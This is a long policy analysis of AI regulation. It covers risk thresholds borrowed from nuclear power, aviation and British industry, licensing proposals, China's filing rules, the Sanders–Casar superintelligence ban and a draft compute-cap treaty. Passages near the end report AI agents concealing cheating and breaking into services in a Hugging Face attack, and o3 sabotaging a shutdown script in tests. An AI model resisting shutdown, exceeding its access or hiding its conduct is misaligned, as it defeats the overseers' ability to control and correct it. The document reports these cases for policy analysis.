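Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. This makes a federal ceiling less likely, but any law will still need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities that override a veto. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte told an industry conference he had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed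 before this Congress ends on 3 January, when any bill that has not become law will lapse. He is also drafting a bill on testing and audits that would set a federal floor, while Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have their own draft on catastrophic risks.

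## How nuclear power and aviation set numerical limits

None of the American AI laws and bills specifies how likely a disaster must be before a developer or official has to act. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used such probability thresholds for decades. They chose the figures themselves, under broad instructions from legislatures, and the figures were not of much use until engineers had learned a great deal about how accidents happen.

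### Nuclear power: a thousandth of other risks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required American reactors to give the public "adequate protection", but Congress left it to the Atomic Energy Commission to define the phrase. The commission also had the job of promoting nuclear power. In 1974, largely because of this conflict, Congress split up the commission and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them.

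Before 1975, engineers had no method for calculating the risk of an ordinary American reactor, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. They assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and built several layers of protection against them, an approach called defence in depth.

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's advisory committee proposed trial limits in 1980. The NRC then held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment, and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting its safety goals in August 1986.

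The goals limit the risk from a reactor relative to the other risks people face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted both limits set at 1%.

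Later guidance for new reactors converts the first goal into a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. That implies that an American has about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in some other accident:

(1 / 2,000) × 0.001 = 1 / 2,000,000

The chance that a reactor's core melts is easier to calculate than the chance that an accident kills someone living nearby, which also depends on the containment building, the wind and the evacuation. In 1983 the NRC set a trial objective of less than one large core melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation. It left this figure out of the 1986 goals. In 1990 it endorsed the figure as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" but refused to make it a requirement. If 100 reactors each had exactly the benchmark risk, one core would melt every 100 years on average, and the chance of at least one melting within 40 years would be about 33%.

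A plant that misses the benchmark does not automatically have to close. Operators must comply with their licences and the NRC's detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the safety goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. Since the late 1990s, the NRC has also expected the operator of a plant above the benchmark to propose only changes that do not increase the risk. Travers (2001) reminded the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy statement "was not a regulation", but it influenced many regulatory decisions.

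The NRC had less success with a third figure. In 1986 it proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they gave up after finding that any release they chose would make the limit far stricter than the health goals.

### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

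Congress tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set the minimum standards it finds necessary for safety, but leaves the figures to the agency. The FAA's current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), updates criteria from 1970. It requires that a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". This means the failure is not expected to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type.

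The accompanying guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines an extremely improbable failure as one with an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a failure exactly at this limit has roughly a 10% chance of ever happening. Less serious failures are allowed to be more frequent, up to about once in 10 million flight hours for one that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers.

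The guidance does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer can propose another way to show that it complies with the rule. But a manufacturer needs the FAA's approval to sell the aircraft, so it can't ignore the standard.

The figure goes back to the standards for Concorde. Accident records of the time showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, and divided the limit equally:

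(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The best-known number in aviation safety comes from the accident record of early airliners and a round guess, not from asking passengers how many deaths they would accept. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it have proved acceptably safe in service, but warns that it is not a target for the accident rate.

### Britain's three bands

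Britain has a more general scheme. After chairing a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish its view of which risks are tolerable. Some experts thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public. HSE disagreed, arguing that people ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks, and published the scheme in 1988. It later extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

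The scheme divides risks into three bands. For a member of the public living near a hazardous site, they are:

- **Intolerable:** a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. The operator must reduce it or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances.
- **Tolerable:** a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, but only if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.
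- **Broadly acceptable:** a risk below 1 in a million a year. HSE does not usually ask for more.

The middle band is the best idea in the scheme. With a single limit, a company has no reason to make its product safer once it is just under the limit, whereas a British operator in the middle band must still justify every safeguard it leaves out. But the bands are easy to misuse, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) criticises how industry applies them.

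HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once, based on studies of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

The state AI laws set almost the same threshold for the number of people harmed, but they set no limit on frequency. A British chemical plant operator that estimates the risk of such an accident at one in 1,000 a year knows it is over the limit, but a California AI developer with the same estimate can still argue that the risk is not "material".

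HSE has been reluctant to enforce its own criterion, though, which is the British one that most resembles the AI laws. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely "societal", meaning that no single person is in much danger but one accident could kill many people. An AI catastrophe would often fit that description, since the risk from a model-assisted pandemic is spread thinly over millions of people.

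### How a number becomes a test

Engineers cannot measure a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophe by flying one aircraft, so they calculate it using a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of smaller failures that could cause the catastrophe. They work out the probability of each combination from failure rates they can measure.

The FAA's guidance includes an example. One part has a 2.5 × 10^-7 chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours. Its backup can fail without anyone noticing, at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period there is a 0.4% chance that the backup is already broken. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both parts are out of action on a flight is

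(2.5 × 10^-7) × (4 × 10^-3) = 1 × 10^-9

This probability is about one in a billion, but the design still fails because the FAA also wants the chance of a hidden failure like the backup's to be no more than 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer can fix this by having mechanics inspect the backup every 250 hours. This turns a limit on deaths into a maintenance instruction that an inspector can check.

A calculated accident risk is only as accurate as the fault tree behind it. Two nuclear plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, have the same owner and basic design, but analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident. After recalculation the figure was two, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Meltdowns have also been more frequent than the benchmark. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the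 world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and cores had melted in five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, though many of the reactors counted were outside the United States and never had to meet the NRC's standards.

Regulators don't rely on numerical limits alone. The FAA normally rejects a design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely the manufacturer says the failure is. The NRC cited the uncertainty of risk calculations as its reason for not making its figures licensing requirements. A false assumption about people can also make a calculation badly wrong, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots did with the 737 MAX.

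### What is missing for AI

An authority could already copy the first step for AI by declaring, for example, that a model must not add more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 50 people. The second step is the obstacle, because AI researchers have few statistics on serious failures and no agreed model of how a capability leads to a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, have failure rates for pumps and valves and broadly agree on how a broken pump leads to a crash.

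Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a way round this. A company or regulator would first choose a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. Suppose the limit is the 1 in 5,000 above, and 20 people a year would try to carry out such an attack with the model's help. Each attempt may then have a chance of success of at most

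(1 / 5,000) / 20 = 1 / 100,000

(This ignores the chance that they would have succeeded without the model.) No trial with volunteers could measure such a small probability. But suppose the attack has four difficult steps and a novice with the model completes each one with probability p. If the steps are independent, the limit is

p^4 = 1 / 100,000, so p ≈ 5.6%

A laboratory could test that on harmless versions of the steps. If 20% of novices completed each step using a model, that model would be well over the threshold.

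The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the four steps are independent. If the same few talented attackers complete all four, the chance of success could be as high as 5.6%, more than 5,000 times the limit. The guess of 20 attackers could also be wrong by a factor of ten. The exercise is still useful because whoever sets the capability threshold has to state these assumptions, so others can challenge them. Companies' current thresholds are based on similar guesses that outsiders never see.

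Researchers have begun to produce the estimates this calculation needs. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The increase is 60 times the British limit for an accident with 50 deaths, although that limit applies to a single industrial activity and the survey covered the whole world. Late in 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. The models divide each attack into steps and combine test results with expert judgement.

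These are informed opinions that no one can yet check against a record of accidents. Developers have been more cautious about giving figures. In its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible, and did not give a probability.

Nuclear and aviation regulators also leave dangers they cannot calculate out of their numerical limits. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about AI. The FAA exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability rules because too many things affect an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For complex software, it also examines how the manufacturer specified, built and checked the system. Until risk estimates improve, AI regulators would do better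 to copy these exceptions than the one-in-a-billion rule. They can require specific safeguards once a model reaches a given capability and inspect how the developer works.

### Who may choose the number?

Even perfect estimates would not determine how much risk is acceptable. A developer profits from releasing a model, while most of the people the model might kill would get little of the profit and never agreed to the danger. How much risk they should bear is therefore a political question. The NRC's history likewise describes setting safety criteria as "predominantly social and political".

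The obvious reply is that legislatures hardly ever choose these numbers either:

| | Numerical limit | Who chose it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear power** | 0.1% of other risks; one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark | The NRC | Policy, used to judge regulations |
| **Aviation** | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | Aviation regulators | Guidance on a binding rule |
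| **British industry** | One in 5,000 a year for an accident with 50 or more deaths | HSE | Guidance on a legal duty to reduce risk |
| **US state AI laws** | None | Each developer judges how likely is too likely | A duty to publish and follow a framework |

Appointed officials and Concorde's regulators could choose a number without a vote. One argument against letting Anthropic or OpenAI do the same is that they lack the mandate those officials had. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* traces HSE's authority to Parliament, which wrote the framework into law and gave HSE the power to enforce it. Legislators can also intervene when they dislike the result. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered changes in how manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times, which the FAA's 2024 guidance implements.

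The officials also did not stand to profit from a loose limit. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating it. A company that sells a model and decides how dangerous it may be combines the same two jobs. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the worst of this conflict, but it would put the decision in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

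Industry can still have good ideas about where to set limits. In 1981 an American trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same limit on serious core damage that the NRC later used as its benchmark. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that utilities would often demand more safety than the public did, because an accident would destroy their own expensive plant. But he accepted that the government had to require containment buildings and remote sites, which protect the neighbours rather than the plant. Similarly, AI developers have strong reasons of their own to stop a model from sabotaging their systems, but weaker ones to stop it from helping someone poison members of the public.

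The legitimacy argument therefore still holds despite the reply, but it supports having a public regulator with a clear mandate set the limit rather than having a legislature write the probability into a statute. The main drawback is delay, because frontier AI changes too fast for the timelines seen in nuclear power and aviation. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its goals. The FAA asked advisers for consistent safety criteria in 2006, received their recommendations in 2010 and issued the rule in 2024.

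In 1983, the NRC published provisional numbers for a two-year trial and barred their use in licensing decisions. An AI regulator could save time by publishing a provisional limit on the same terms and requiring the largest developers to estimate how close each model comes to it and state their assumptions. No developer would lose a product over a bad estimate during the trial, and the regulator would learn how much the developers' estimates differ before making the limit binding.

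## Licences and approval before release

A regulator with a firm limit must still decide when to apply it. Under the emergency powers in the two House bills, a developer may release a model unless the government stops it, whereas a licence requires the government's permission first. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or the regulator is slow. Under a licence, the model stays unreleased if officials do nothing, so the developer has a strong reason to produce evidence.

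A law can require a licence for the developer, the training run or the release, or some combination of these. A company needs a developer licence, like a bank charter, to operate at all, and the regulator looks at its management, security and past conduct. A training licence is like the permit a utility needs before it builds a reactor. There is no model to test yet, so the regulator has to judge the planned compute and safeguards. A release licence is like the certificate an aircraft design needs before it carries passengers. The regulator can test the finished model, but the developer's own staff may have used it for months by then. The law can also require approval for internal use.

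### Who proposed licences, and who still wants them

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also suggested safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and independent audits.

Two months later Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and 22 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a careful early case for licensing. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, enforced by a regulator. One option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop it. But they thought licences were justified only for the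 riskiest activities, and warned that the burden might be excessive for the models of 2023.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing models like GPT-4. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

Most of these people have since moved away from licences. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He has since moved partly back towards his earlier position by proposing shared capability limits. Anderljung later helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, which requires no approval before release. Sara Hooker, another of the 2023 co-authors, published her critique of compute thresholds in 2024.

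Blumenthal and Hawley replaced licences with compulsory tests in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department before release, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but only Congress could adopt it. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days of enactment, so the senators postponed the question of licences.

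Dario Amodei of Anthropic is now closer to the 2023 position than Altman is. In November 2026 he called for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and for independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A power to block is weaker than a licence because the company can proceed unless the government objects.

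### China's filing system

China has the closest thing to a licensing system in force. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials review the service before they accept the filing, and the company normally waits for their acceptance before it launches. They had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

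The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. Its pass marks are numerical:

- In a manual check of at least 4,000 random items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.
- In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it ought to refuse, in a sample of at least 300.
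- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it ought to answer, again in a sample of at least 300.

American and European laws contain no such figures. But the standard mainly tests content. It lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. None of the pass marks measures whether a model could break into a well-defended network, help someone grow a pathogen or escape its developer's control.

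The marks would also be far too low for such dangers. A model that refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon would probably still answer someone who rephrased the request fifty times. That weakness may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions for making nerve gas.

China's rules do not cover research or internal use that offers no service to the Chinese public, so a company could train and use a very dangerous model without filing it. China has shown that a government can review hundreds of AI services and still have a strong industry, but not that officials can decide whether a model is too dangerous to exist.

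### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released an outline of a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 but has not introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter and have to renew it every ten years. Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest.

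Jayapal would also require approval for individual products. A company would have to show that a high-risk system was safe in an isolated government testing facility before releasing it, and federal inspectors could trigger the system's emergency shutdown. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. This combination makes sense because ten years is far too long between checks on a frontier developer, and testing each high-risk system would fill the gap. But Broadband Breakfast reports no pass mark for those tests, and the outline does not define "AI company".

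The role for Congress is the weakest part of the plan. CB Insights, a market research firm, counted 498 private AI companies worldwide worth at least $1 billion in August 2025. If 250 companies needed approval from Congress every ten years, Congress would have to vote on 25 a year, and each company would have a strong reason to lobby.

American banking has had similar problems with licensing. In the early nineteenth century, a bank usually needed a special act of its state legislature, which led to bribery and favouritism. In 1838, New York began to let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank. The federal system that Jayapal takes as her model leaves charters to an official, the Comptroller of the Currency.

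Her charters would cover much more than safety. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, which would force Google and Amazon to split up. Companies would also need union representatives on their boards and permission to use copyrighted works. There may be good arguments for all of this, but a legislator who wanted only a test for dangerous models would have to accept the other requirements too.

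### A government hazard scale

Jayapal leaves open which models are dangerous and what safeguards they need. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an outline from November 2026, addresses both questions. It is unsigned and so has no known political support, but its design is worth considering.

Under this plan, the standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

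The outline bases its levels on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. At the lowest biosafety level, researchers work with harmless microbes on an open bench. At the highest, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed suits or cabinets. Anthropic borrowed this idea in 2023 for its AI safety levels, including ASL-3. Under the outline, the government would define what each level means, instead of each company deciding for itself.

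The comparison is limited because the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by the amount of radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can weigh, whereas evaluators have to infer an AI model's hazard from tests that the model may detect. Six months is also very little time for so many agencies to agree, but they could do it if they started with descriptions like those in the companies' own frameworks, chose the strictest reasonable version of each and revised them later.

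Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to models and facilities. They would check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level while the company was still building it. The government already stations staff at large banks and nuclear power plants in this way. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, the examiners would not need the company's invitation, and the company could not send them away.

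But the outline doesn't say that examiners can stop a model, and finding a problem is often not enough to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI examiner should therefore be able to set a deadline for fixing a problem. A company that missed the deadline could not use or release the model until it had fixed the problem, which would turn the hazard scale into a licensing system.

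The outline goes further for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, requiring independent testing before deployment. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and could be liable for harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the strictest of the American proposals on 23 September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems, and federal approval before deploying them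 (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties would probably deter even a company that expected to win the AI race.

The pause would halt work on models at 10^25 FLOP, the same compute threshold at which the EU imposes extra obligations. It would cover models like Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024. A developer could still train any number of models just below the threshold and make them more capable with better algorithms. If Congress wanted a temporary pause on the most dangerous work, a higher compute threshold combined with capability tests would work better.

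The condition for ending the pause also invites obstruction. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, because Republicans objected to the bureau's structure. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, senators who disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm officials, so the industry would want the regulator to be well staffed.

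### Do today's models already count as superintelligence?

The permanent ban depends on a two-part definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or one with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Because "or" joins the two parts, a system that meets either is illegal. Stan, who cites the text of the bill, gives the same two parts but describes the first as covering "most domains or tasks".

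Whether a 2026 model meets the first part depends on which humans it has to beat. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI believes Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems. Most adults could not do either. The best models may well be ahead of a typical adult in most kinds of intellectual work that a person can do at a computer, but they are probably not ahead of the best specialist in each field. In February, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

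The result also depends on whether tasks or domains are counted. Suppose a regulator divides human thinking into ten domains with 100 tasks in all, and a model beats people in four domains that contain 60 of the tasks. The model exceeds humans in most tasks but not in most domains. Under Stan's wording, a prosecutor could choose whichever count favoured a conviction.

No published evidence shows that any current model meets the second part of the definition. The closest case is the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the system had also accessed four other services, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own. The agents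 showed planning, concealment and skill at hacking, but overthrowing a government would take far more. A regulator could not test for that directly, so it would have to decide which lesser abilities add up to a capacity to disempower humanity, and the definition gives no guidance on this.

Other accounts of the bill have different criteria:

| Wording | Do models of 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Summary of 3 September:** matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Very probably |
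| **Announcement of 23 September, first part:** exceeds humans across most domains | Perhaps, compared with a typical adult; probably not, compared with specialists |
| **Announcement of 23 September, second part:** able to destroy or disempower humanity | No evidence that any does |
| **Crowell & Moring's account:** speeds up AI research, enters secured systems without authorisation, keeps running when a human tries to shut it down | Yes, if one is enough; unclear, if all are necessary |

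*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, contains the broader wording. It also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceeds", and "a broad range" with "most", was an improvement because the earlier wording would almost certainly have banned products already on sale.

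Crowell & Moring's list is harder to explain. The law firm may have merged two parts of the bill, because the announcement treats similar abilities, such as resisting shutdown, as dangerous capabilities that the new department must monitor and remove. On the firm's reading, the attack on Hugging Face by itself meets the criterion of unauthorised access. The evidence on shutdown is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs when it was not instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. The test was contrived, though, and editing a script is much easier than defeating an engineer who can cut the power.

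These ambiguities would leave the law open to challenge in court, because American judges can strike down a criminal law too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. Congress could avoid the problem by directing the department to publish specific tests and making it a crime to build a model that fails them. The department, rather than Congress, would then set the threshold, as nuclear and aviation regulators do.

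The Sanders and Casar bill to ban AI superintelligence has little chance of passing before January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

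Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, plans a narrower one that would ban models capable of improving themselves until Congress has put safeguards in place. He would still have to define self-improvement, which Anthropic has found difficult even for its own policy.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics suspected Altman, who ran the leading AI company, of this motive when he asked Congress in 2023 to require licences.

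The best evidence for this worry comes from the US airline industry. Until 1978 an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled services on the main routes, and granted none.

But when Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares, the FAA continued to certify the safety of airlines and aircraft, and many new airlines started up. The board had asked whether the public needed another airline, which let existing airlines argue that it did not. A safety regulator has no reason to ask that question. An AI licence is much less likely to protect incumbents if the law allows the regulator to consider only safety and requires it to approve every applicant that meets the standard.

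The cost of applying would still favour large companies. An application that costs $10 million is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Congress could exempt small developers whose models are far below any dangerous capability, but those with dangerous models would still have to apply. The government could reduce the burden by paying for the tests, though it would need a source of funding.

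Much of the support for binding rules now comes from organisations that don't sell AI models. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups joined ARI in asking the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards (ARI, 2026). They asked for independent evaluations rather than licences, but they are very unlikely to have been trying to protect OpenAI from competitors.

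Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences would concentrate control of the technology in a few companies, and that a flaw in a model everyone depends on would then affect everyone. They would rather strengthen the things that attackers target. This is convincing for cyberattacks, since defenders can repair software, but it takes much longer to prepare a population for a new pathogen. Even for cyberattacks, the argument supports using both licences and stronger defences.

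A licensing system also gives power to the government. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic shows how an official might use a licence to punish a company, and delaying an application would attract less attention than ordering a product's withdrawal. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar danger in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go promptly before a judge and prove that a ban was justified. An AI law could copy the deadline and the quick review but leave the burden of proof with the developer, unless the courts decided that releasing a model was protected speech.

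### Delay, open weights and a shortage of experts

American drug law has dealt with slow regulatory decisions in two ways. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days of its application. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

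It makes sense to require positive approval for AI models in the highest hazard category and to approve the rest automatically after a deadline. Reviews need not add much time if examiners begin during training. Amodei has suggested that companies wait up to 90 days before using a model to build its successor, which shows that at least one leading developer considers a pause of that length bearable. Urgent fixes to a released model would need a faster route, or known faults would stay in use while the developer waited for approval.

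A licence for release is especially useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. But an American licensing rule would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and Americans could download them within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say that falling costs will also let more people train such models themselves. Licences can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it for ever. The delay is worth little unless governments and companies use it to prepare.

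The remaining objection is that no agency could run a licensing system. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues question whether government has the technical methods and expertise to do so. CAISI's small budget and loss of directors make that doubt hard to dismiss. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers NIST standards, which are usually voluntary and easy to revise. Voluntary standards are a good way to develop tests, but they do not bind developers.

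Lack of money is the easier problem to fix. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and Jayapal would fund her proposed authority in the same way. The lack of agreed tests is more serious, because an agency that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either approve nearly everything or block nearly everything. Congress could begin by establishing the hazard scale and the examiners, then require licences only for hazards on which examiners have shown they reach consistent verdicts. Cyberattacks would probably come first, since a tester can see whether a break-in has succeeded.

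## A draft treaty that would cap training compute

A licence binds only companies within one government's jurisdiction, so a developer elsewhere can still train a model that the licence forbids. Researchers have drafted treaties to close this gap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with some of its principles drawn from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

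A longer draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to lead to catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

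### What the draft would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before training a model, so the draft limits training compute instead:

| Training compute | Rule | A run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10^22 FLOP** | No permission needed | 16 Nvidia H100 chips running for a week |
| **10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens (7.5 × 10^22) |
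| **Above 10^24 FLOP** | Forbidden | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) |
| **More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty** | Forbidden | About 0.3% of the compute that went into Llama 3.1 405B |

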